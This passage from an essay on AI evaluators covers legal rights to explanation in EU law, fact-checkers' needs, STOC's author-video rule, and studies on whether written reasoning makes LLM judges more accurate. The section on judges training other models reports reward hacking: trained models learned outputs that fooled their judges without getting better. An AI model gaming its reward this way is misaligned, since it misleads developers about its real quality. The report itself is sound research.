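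Scott Robbins argued in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that demands of this kind often have the wrong target. Policy documents tend to require that AI systems be explicable, but the need for reasons comes from the decision and the harm it could do. A refused loan calls for reasons whether a clerk or a program refused it, while a program that does something harmless needs none. This seems right, and it means the same evaluator can need to explain its verdicts in one job but not in another. A reward model that scores practice answers during training isn't deciding anything about a student, but it would be if a school used it to mark exams.

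Robbins's argument for the "catch" in his title is less convincing. He argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case we could write an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. But people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. An editor knows that a councillor's party is irrelevant to whether a post is misleading, but still couldn't write a complete rule for "misleading".

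### When the thing judged is a text

Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Robbins mostly discuss decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The verdict on the bus-lane post is about a sentence, but it can still affect the councillor who wrote it. Her interest in self-advocacy is weaker than a job applicant's if she can easily post the same thing elsewhere, and stronger if one platform carries most of the town's political discussion. The argument from autonomy hardly applies to her, because one label rarely changes someone's life, but it would apply to a doctoral student whose thesis an evaluator failed.

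Lazar's argument applies best to AI evaluators because it needs no identifiable victim. If a rumour has no known author, nobody can complain on the author's behalf, but a platform that marks it false for ten million readers still exercises power over what they believe. The argument might also apply to a reward model, since its scores shape how a chatbot talks to everyone who uses it. The public would then need an account of the standards behind the scores, because explanations of several million individual scores would tell them very little.

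### What European law requires

Three European laws could require the user of an AI evaluator to give reasons, even when its verdict is correct.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

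An expert told that court that the woman needed the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

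The court's reason was close to Vredenburgh's. People have a right to contest such decisions, and they can't use it properly without knowing why the decision went against them. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

This right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The court has read "decision" broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 ruling treated a credit score as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract. An AI mark could likewise count as a decision if a university fails students largely because of it, especially as the court held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers are the personal data of the person who wrote them. A false-information label on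 one post probably isn't significant enough, but automatically suspending a political candidate's account during an election might be. In August 2026 the EU was still negotiating amendments to the GDPR, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has a right to explanation that also covers decisions that a person helps to make. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right belongs to anyone subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has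 been published* includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. The education entry includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which covers automatic essay marking. No entry covers fact-checking, so the right does not extend to false-information labels.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86's wording may not guarantee that. A college could tell a student, "The program gave your essay 54, the examiner adopted that mark, and the pass mark is 60." This describes the program's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the student still can't tell what was wrong with the essay.

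It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86, but moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The right is therefore formally in force, but the category it depends on is not. The most natural reading is that nobody can rely on the right until December 2027, though the regulation doesn't address the point. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private college that keeps using an unchanged marking program from 2026 might therefore never have to give its students an explanation under Article 86.

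Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, fits the councillor's case most closely. A company that hosts users' content must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes their post, cuts off payments or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The statement must set out the facts the company relied on, any use of automation, the law or term in question, why the post conflicts with it, and how to appeal. Platforms, except those run by small firms, must also handle complaints and can't leave the outcome to automation alone.

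If the platform shows the bus-lane post to fewer people because its terms forbid misleading claims, the councillor gets a statement. If it only adds a label, it's unclear whether she gets one. Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of a post and gives removal, disabled access and demotion as examples, and a label doesn't obviously belong with these. However, the European Commission's public database of such statements lets platforms record "labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction. A fact-checking organisation that publishes a verdict on its own website doesn't have to give the councillor a statement under this article, because it isn't hosting her post. Readers have no right to a statement in any of these cases.

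Article 17 also requires less than the GDPR in one respect. The platform must explain why the post breaks the rule, but not how its evaluator reached that conclusion. A justification written after the verdict could satisfy Article 17 if the facts in it are the ones the platform relied on.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers use AI evaluators and also have to explain their own verdicts. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, conducted in the summer of 2024. They wanted different things explained at different steps of fact-checking.

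They worried least about tools that search social media for claims worth checking, because a missed claim does little harm and they can run several tools side by side. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one tool picked out figures and words such as "highest" and "lowest", and this rough theory was enough for him to work with.

They wanted more explanation from tools that gather evidence: which sources the tool had searched, why it rated a document as relevant, and which passage it relied on. They also wanted to know what evidence was missing, so they could phone an official or an academic. They prefer primary sources such as court records and raw statistics, whereas automated fact-checkers mostly use news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. For the bus-lane claim, they would want the page of the transport report that lists the six routes rather than a news story about the report.

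They wanted the tool to connect its verdict to particular pieces of evidence. A Polish fact-checker asked for timestamps and screenshots showing where a video looked manipulated, which she could show to her readers. They also wanted the tool to describe its procedure in terms a journalist would use, for example that it had searched a year of someone's tweets for certain keywords. One tool had linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, and an American journalist who used the tool said she had no idea what the paper meant. Seven of the ten wanted to know about the tool's origins, especially its training data, partly because some tools failed on African accents or on languages other than English.

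They have little use for a verdict without an explanation because they can't publish it. Nine of the ten raised replicability, the idea that readers should be able to repeat the check step by step. Some avoided paid tools because their readers couldn't use them. A Polish editor said that a program that only labelled claims true or false "would be censorship", which is close to Lazar's complaint about power that nobody can examine.

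Confidence scores didn't solve the problem. The same editor asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another fact-checker said a figure of 70% would make him more sceptical unless the tool gave a reason for its doubt, for example that the author of a key report had many retracted papers.

Yet an unexplained verdict can serve as a second opinion, even if it can't support an article. An Indian fact-checker who was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated became more confident when a detector also flagged it, and several people ran the same image or video through more than one detector.

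The interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to match what happened inside the tool. Three would accept a clear explanation that didn't, while an American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Some found it hard to say how they reach their own verdicts and spoke of instinct, and one said that research can be chaotic while the published article has to go step by step. They give readers a justification with evidence, and they mostly asked the same of AI tools.

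Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, and people may ask for explanations that wouldn't improve their work. Some complaints, such as those about ChatGPT's wrong answers on Ukrainian public figures, concern models from 2024, but people would still need something to publish even if the models were better.

### A conference that makes authors explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires an explanation in addition to a proof. Proofs are the hardest case in which to justify demanding an explanation, because a correct proof already establishes the result. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The previous two conferences each received about 800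 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and presents the work. The talk should cover the problem's relevance, the ideas behind the proof, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

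A paper with a flawless proof can therefore fail. Checking a proof, by hand or with a program, shows whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the theorem is interesting, which of the paper's forty pages contain the new idea, whether the method would work on a neighbouring problem, or whether the author could answer a question about it. The committee cares whether the author can answer questions, even when it has no doubts about the proof, because STOC is also a place where researchers meet, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is little use to the audience.

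A recorded talk is only a loose test of understanding, because an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a video to ask why the third lemma is necessary. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but ten minutes for each of 1,665 papers would take more than 270 hours. The rule also favours good speakers over authors who understand their work well, although reviewers are instructed to ignore production quality.

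Under STOC's call for papers, reviewers may also use language models if the authors consent and people remain responsible for every review and decision. The video requirement applies only to authors, even though a reviewer can sign a model's verdict without understanding it, much as an author can submit a model's proof without understanding it.

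## Does writing out reasons make a model a more accurate judge?

STOC asks authors to explain even proofs that nobody doubts. Developers of AI evaluators may instead want reasons in order to get more verdicts right. Researchers have tested whether this works by running the same models with and without reasoning before the verdict. Some found that reasoning first adds about ten points of accuracy, and others found that it usually lowers accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from how they asked for the verdict.

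### Why it could help and why it could hurt

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, so an evaluator that must answer immediately has little capacity for checks in which one step depends on another. Suppose a post says that bus lanes cut journey times by 12% on average, and a transport report gives the times before and after for each of six routes. To check the claim, the evaluator has to turn twelve times into six percentages and then average them. It can write the percentages down and read them back when it works out the average, but if it has to answer immediately, it can only estimate.

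Writing out reasons can also make a model's verdict less accurate. If the evaluator misreads a cut of 4% as 40% early on, the error carries into everything it writes afterwards, including the verdict. It may also give weight to something irrelevant, for instance by marking the post down for leaving out what the lanes cost. And a written argument usually ends up supporting one side, even if the model was close to undecided when it began.

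### Sharpening

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied this loss of uncertainty, which they call sharpening. Before outputting a score, an LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible score. Developers usually keep the most likely score and discard the probabilities.

Suppose a judge marks two answers out of 5. It gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.70 and a 5 with probability 0.30. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so a developer who keeps only that score sees a tie. The means are different:

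A: 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45

B: 0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.30

The judge slightly prefers A, so A has the higher mean score. Suppose the judge first writes a few sentences about each answer and calls both "solid, with small gaps". It will then give each a 4 with near certainty, so both means will be about 4 and the preference for A will disappear.

Another line of reasoning might have ended differently. If reasoning produces each score at the rate given by the original probabilities, A scores higher 31.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.70), B scores higher 16.5% of the time, and the other 52% are ties. A developer could have the judge reason many times and average the scores, but it would take about 55 lines of reasoning per answer to put A ahead 95% of the time. A single pass without reasoning gives the probabilities directly.

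The example assumes that writing out reasons gives the judge no new information. If the judge finds an arithmetic error in B while writing, its original probabilities were wrong and should be replaced. Sharpening does harm when the reasoning adds no information to the first impression.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with four judges: GPT-4o and three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They used two benchmarks, RewardBench and MT-Bench, which consist of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. The judges scored responses from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the standard deviation of its probabilities averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one. Across all four judges, scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases when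 the researchers used the mean. (A case is one judge and one way of scoring on one part of the benchmarks, so the 40 aren't independent.)

The smaller models needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus got 75.4% right with an explanation and 33.4% without, which is worse than guessing. Its developers had trained it to write feedback before its verdict, so being asked for only a verdict may have been unfamiliar. Yet the same model reached 81.6% without an explanation when it scored each response separately and the researchers compared the mean scores.

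### Why the experiments disagree

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can either answer directly or write out a long "thinking" text first. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points, to about 90%. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on maths and code, from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons, and by one point on ordinary chat, where it was already 95% without thinking.

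More computation alone doesn't explain this gain. Combining three direct verdicts tripled the computation but raised accuracy on maths and code by less than a point. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt added 4.5 points on average and took eight times the computation of a direct verdict, compared with 1.8 times for thinking. The thinking judge's verdicts were also more stable. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one response, its verdicts stayed the same 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the direct judge.

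Thinking helped less on safety, where the judge has to decide whether a chatbot should have refused a request. It left the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 72%, while a written rubric describing a good refusal raised it to 84%. The 4-billion-parameter model also did better with the rubric than with thinking, scoring 95% compared with 88%. Even with thinking, the smallest model stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing on both safety and difficult chat.

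The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Wang and colleagues' figures for a single model show both results. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench comparisons that Llama-3.1-8B judged correctly, counting each tie as half a correct answer.

| How the judge gives its verdict | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Names the better response; most likely answer kept | 68.9 | 58.9 |
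| Names the better response; probabilities averaged | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Scores each response; most likely score kept | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Scores each response; mean score used | 72.7 | 79.3 |

Writing an explanation raises accuracy by ten points when the judge names a winner and the developer keeps only the name, but lowers it by 6.6 points when the judge scores each response and the developer takes the mean. The best result in the table comes from a judge that wrote no explanation. The ten-point gain is about what Jayarao and colleagues found when their judges compared two responses and named the better one, the format in which small models depend most on reasoning.

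The kind of reasoning matters too. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, mostly from models not trained to reason at length. A judge that writes only a couple of sentences may commit to one side without writing enough to check anything. Qwen 3's thinking mode produces much longer text, and its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, trained to imitate a larger model's scores with different amounts of reasoning. Agreement with the larger model, where 100 is perfect, was 79.9 for the version that wrote 43 tokens on average, 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with 982. The version that wrote the least also had about a quarter less training data, which may explain some of its lower agreement.

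In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen AI judges with and without written explanations, but measured consistency instead of accuracy. Each judge compared six answers to a question in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders, and was counted as inconsistent on a pair if its two verdicts didn't match. In the hard set, the same model had written all six answers, so they differed only slightly. On that set, removing explanations raised inconsistency from 41% to 65% of pairs for Qwen3-30B and from 42% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Inconsistency barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25% to 24%, and fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

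The results don't fully fit Feng and colleagues' interpretation that weaker judges need explanations and some of the best can do without them. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges, yet its inconsistency fell from 50% to 42% when it stopped explaining. The small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor test because it reasons before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask for an explanation. On the easier set, where six models of very different ability had written the answers, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without explanations.

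A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict whichever order the answers appeared in. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models also made more errors on questions with known answers. However, that comparison between models doesn't establish that a given model becomes more accurate when explaining makes it more consistent.

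They also found that inconsistency fell by 16% when the judge wrote criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, which takes less computation than explaining every comparison. This suggests that a judge that reasons afresh about each pair partly changes its standards from one pair to the next.

Many verdicts, such as whether a story is complex or a translation reads well, require no calculation. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. The ratings came without reasons, so the researchers had a larger model reason about each item up to sixteen times and kept the first attempt that reached the human rating.

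The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that the judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.197 before training, 0.281 after training on the reasoning and ratings together, and 0.191 after training on the ratings alone. Ignoring ties, training on both modestly raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered as people did, from 60% to 64%.

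The effect of writing out reasons also varied a good deal. Tau rose from 0.177 to 0.463 for the complexity of stories, but fell from 0.275 to 0.048, almost no relation, for how engaging the same stories were. The researchers suspect that they had too little good data on engagement. The comparison with ratings alone may also overstate the benefit of reasoning. They started with a model already trained to reason, so training it to output bare ratings took away a method it relied on.

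### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model doesn't write anything, but it avoids the problem in the sharpening example because it can score one answer 4.45 and another 4.30. A generative reward model scores somewhat less finely but can check the answers. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng et al., 2025) compared many models of both kinds on three benchmarks of paired responses.

The best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. GPT-4o, the best of the models that write a short critique, averaged 77.7%, so a short critique gave no advantage here. Models trained to reason at length ranged from 64.3% for one with 7 billion parameters to 81.7% for one with 32 billion. The researchers' own model, with 14 billion, reached 84.2%.

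Which model did better depended on the benchmark, which the averages don't show. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored 95.1% and the researchers' reasoning model 92.1%. On RM-Bench, which demands more reasoning, the scalar model scored 70.9% and the reasoning model 85.9%. The reasoning model also led by about four points on the third benchmark, RMB. Writing out reasons therefore seems to help most when the better response is hard to recognise without working through it, as Jayarao and colleagues found with maths and code.

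Jiao and colleagues think a judge that considers everything at once examines nothing closely. Their method, branch-and-rethink, has two turns. In the first, the model picks a few criteria (2.5 on average) from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and chooses the better one. For the bus-lane post, it might pick factual accuracy and note that the 40% figure may not cover every route, then go back to the report to count the routes.

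Both turns improved accuracy. Without the second, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points on RMB because it gave too much weight to small flaws it noticed at the start. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points when the second turn ignored the findings of the first. Training rewarded only a correct final choice, with a heavy penalty for breaking the two-turn format. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and output only an answer, and it scored lower. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the league table, in which the models also differ in size, age and training data.

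Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three and four, which the researchers attribute to the model inventing errors as it kept rechecking. Feng and colleagues also saw judgments get worse when they had copies of one model debate each other before giving a verdict, with Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on hard pairs rising from 39% to 65%. Panels of different models that judged separately and pooled their verdicts were usually a little more consistent than their best member.

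Several independent judges may therefore be a better use of computation than a longer argument by one judge. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), from Amazon, applies this idea to the difficult task of finding mistakes in other models' long reasoning. It reports that a group of open-weight models, which gave initial verdicts and then deliberated under a moderator, found these mistakes more accurately than single judges from the Claude and Gemini families, at 8 to 16% of the cost. Because the jury's members also deliberate, the result doesn't separate the benefit of having several judges from the benefit of discussion, but the jury differs from the debates that failed in having a moderator and a mix of models.

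Writing out reasons makes judging slower. On two H100 chips, the 70-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.25 seconds per judgement and the 14-billion-parameter branch-and-rethink model took 15.9 seconds. At those speeds, a million judgements made one after another would take about three days with the scalar model and six months with the branch-and-rethink model. Jiao and colleagues reply that training systems can generate rewards in parallel with other work, and that a noisy reward does more damage than a slow one.

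### When judges train other models

Liu and colleagues tested that last point by using judges as reward models. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the ground truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores on a scale from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned from the scores alone, while the reasoning judges also learned from the text that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. The researchers then used each judge to train three small language models and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

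Every non-reasoning judge eventually gave the models it was training scores close to 9, while those models' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward was supposed to measure. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed it. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

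An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b before it was used for training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, yet training with it led to much higher scores.

However, the models had earned their high scores by learning to produce outputs that fooled the judges, including gpt-oss-120b, instead of giving better answers. The reasoning judges had apparently matched the large model's preferences so closely that they shared its weaknesses. They were more accurate by the experiment's standard, but a developer who wanted a useful chatbot would have been no better off using them.

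Liu and colleagues also tested whether the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge could match reasoning judges when given a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the models trained with it still hacked the reward. A rubric is written before anyone has seen the response, so it can't account for what is odd about a particular one.

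Reasoning alone didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained other reasoning judges only by rewarding correct scores, without showing them gpt-oss-120b's text. These judges also wrote out their reasoning, but the models they trained hacked the reward much as before. Unlike these judges, the successful ones had learned how gpt-oss-120b reasoned and had enough room to reason at length. Versions trained on gpt-oss-120b's shorter reasoning did worse.

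### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

If reasoning helps with only some comparisons, a developer can save money by using it selectively. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. The largest gains for the money again came in maths and coding, where a judge has to verify steps. Gains on safety and general knowledge were small and sometimes negative. Reasoning was mostly redundant when the question called for a fact or a short answer, or when the better response was obvious on the surface, because the judge usually reached the same verdict without it. It made verdicts worse when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

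The potential gain from reasoning was also smaller for larger judges, because they got more right without it. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much reasoning would help a much stronger model on the same comparisons, although people also give stronger models harder things to judge.

On three collections of comparisons, reasoning used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict. Jayarao and colleagues reported a lower figure of 1.8 times, but theirs includes the computation needed to read the prompt and both responses. A judge has to do that reading either way, so the extra writing makes up a smaller part of their total.

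*Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a router, a small network that selects which comparisons the judge should reason about. The developer sets a limit on average compute per comparison, measured in multiples of what a direct verdict uses. If reasoning uses five times as much compute as a direct verdict and the limit is 2, the judge can reason about a quarter of the cases, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The router has to select the quarter where reasoning helps most.

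To do this, it learns a price for computation. In simplified form, the judge should reason when

gain in the chance of a correct verdict > price × extra cost.

Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per unit of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to answer directly. For a comparison of two proofs, reasoning might raise the chance of a correct verdict from 0.65 to 0.95 and use five times as much compute as answering directly. The gain of 0.30 exceeds the extra penalty of 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, so the judge reasons. For a question about a capital city, reasoning might raise the chance by 0.02 and use three times as much compute. The extra penalty of 0.10 exceeds that gain, so the judge answers directly. During training, the penalty per unit rises when the router exceeds its compute budget and falls when it stays under budget.

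The router has to predict the gain in advance. It is trained on 40,000 comparisons that the judge has already answered in both modes, and it uses numerical summaries of the prompt and the two responses. Because new comparisons may differ from these, the researchers give extra weight during training to cases where the chosen mode was wrong when they estimate accuracy, and to cases that use a lot of compute when they estimate compute use. In a test where new comparisons needed more compute than the training ones, a version with only the compute weighting stayed within its compute limit but lost some accuracy.

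On comparisons like those in its training data, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, and often exceeded it, with about half the computation. It could do better because it skipped reasoning in cases where reasoning would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On benchmarks it had not trained on, it still beat a router that made the judge reason just as often but at random. Larger budgets soon stopped helping. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 85.5% at a budget of 2 to 86.7% at a budget of 3, and did not rise further at 4.

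A platform could use the same approach to decide which posts deserve a full check. But the router has to choose before the judge examines the post, so it goes by what the post looks like. "New bus lanes cut journey times by 40%" looks like a simple factual claim that the judge could check by finding the number in the report. A router that had learned to save money on such claims might send it to the quick judge, which could find the 40% and miss the other five routes.

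## How much of a quality judgement can be put into words?

An evaluator that computes its verdict from stated criteria, as *Prosa*'s checklists do, can use only what somebody has put into words. If good judges know more than they can say, the evaluator will make mistakes that they wouldn't.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished somatic (bodily) tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, from collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by taking part in a group whose norms keep shifting. A new reporter, for example, learns what the newsroom counts as news this way. An AI evaluator has no body, but it might learn some collective knowledge from a record of what a group has rewarded.

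In 2022, one critic of demands for transparent reasoning used AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to argue that a good judgement can't always be put into words. Part of AlphaGo searches ahead, and a person can follow that part as a list of moves. The other part is a neural network that rates how promising a position is, based on a huge number of earlier games that nobody could write out as an argument. If a spectator asked AlphaGo to justify a rating, it could print a few lines of play that end well. But it would have picked those lines to agree with the rating, so a flaw in one of them would be little reason to change the rating. AlphaGo would play worse if it had to choose whichever move had the best printable argument.

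The critic still thinks that someone with a strong hunch should call it a hunch and say what it rests on, such as a hundred similar cases and how often their earlier hunches were right. Go players can build that kind of track record because games have winners, but a short story has no equivalent result to check a hunch against.

### Three ways to predict what people prefer

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure the share of people's preferences that written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing judgements of them, from software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some of the judgements are decisions to merge a piece of code, accept a paper or award a prize, but about 300 million come from totals of votes, likes and other engagement.

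The researchers defined 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories readers upvoted, and compared three kinds of predictor:

1. The first uses only programs, which might check whether a code change passes its tests or how a story is divided into paragraphs.
2. The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which an LLM judge applies to each text.
3. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and what happened to them, with or without the scores from the first two, whichever works better.

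The verifiability gap is the improvement from the first predictor to the second, and it measures what people can state but a program can't check. The articulability gap is the improvement from the second to the third, and it measures what a model can learn from the judgements beyond what the criteria capture.

Suppose each predictor sees two stories from a Reddit writing forum, one that readers upvoted heavily and one that they didn't, and has to say which is which. A coin would be right 50% of the time. The programs are right 60.9% of the time, the programs and criteria together 66.5%, and the trained model 79.2%. So

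verifiability gap = 66.5 − 60.9 = 5.6 points

articulability gap = 79.2 − 66.5 = 12.7 points.

The trained model beats a coin flip by 29.2 points. The programs and criteria together account for 16.5 of those points, or 57%, and nobody put the other 43% into words. These percentages are shares of what the trained model can predict, which is less than everything readers responded to. With more training data, the model would probably predict votes better, and the 57% would shrink.

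### Results by field

By this measure, criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Results varied more between individual tasks, where criteria missed up to 28% of the predictable preference in coding and up to 26% in mathematics.

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria captured about 85% of what made jokes popular on Reddit. One of the strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which does explain something about a joke. Another was "virality/shareability", which names a reason without explaining it, because a judge still needs its own sense of what people like to share. Some of that 85% therefore comes from tacit knowledge that the judge model has and the criteria don't spell out.

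In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely helped to predict which answer the asker would accept on a question-and-answer site. They picked the accepted answer in at most 55% of pairs. Criteria such as whether the argument was brief, clear and free of logical jumps predicted it better. Correctness could still be objective, because if several answers are correct, the asker may accept the one that is easiest to follow. An evaluator that only has to judge whether a proof is valid doesn't need to predict that choice.

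For papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, criteria captured 64% of the predictable part of selection for a highlighted talk, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The researchers suggest that small research communities set their own standards and that newcomers learn them by taking part. Across 28 tasks, the gap left by the criteria also tended to be larger when more people contributed to the judgement (a correlation of 0.46). This fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. However, the researchers call the association modest, and it leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

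The gap affects which texts an evaluator would select. When the trained model and the criteria led to different picks from the same group of papers, the model's pick was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's. For stories, the model's pick was the popular one 1.5 times as often.

The researchers also had both predictors rank pools of texts written mostly by language models. The trained model's top choice averaged around the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice averaged only about the 60th percentile in the trained model's. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. They argue that selecting for stated criteria removes the unstated part of people's preferences, while the reverse does much less damage. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria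 favoured a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The trained model favoured a first-person account with top marks for voice and zero for escalation and payoff.

Some of this asymmetry is expected, because the trained model can learn most of what the criteria measure, along with things they don't. The researchers also had no human ratings of the machine-written texts and didn't train a model on either score. The experiment is a reason to worry about training chatbots on written criteria alone, but it doesn't show how much their writing would suffer.

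### Could someone still find the missing criteria?

The gap may exist because nobody thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues tested this with four automatic methods of finding criteria. One repeatedly gives a language model the texts that the current criteria get wrong and has it propose new ones. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.5%, with an estimated ceiling of 66.8%.

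They estimated what further searching would add with a method that ecologists use to work out how many species a survey has missed. If the last round of searching improved accuracy by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the criteria still missing should add at most about

G × μ / (1 − μ).

For example, if the last round added 0.6 points and 40% of its proposals were new, the criteria not yet found should add no more than about 0.4 points. This estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so it could be too low if nobody has proposed one of the best criteria. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

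A short search for criteria can lead us to underestimate how much of a judgement can be put into words. In one task, the staff of a television comedy show had picked the best jokes that viewers sent in under a hashtag. The first set of criteria identified the staff's picks in 52.9% of pairs, compared with 73.2% for the trained model, which would suggest that most of the staff's taste could not be put into words. After more searching, the criteria reached 70.3%.

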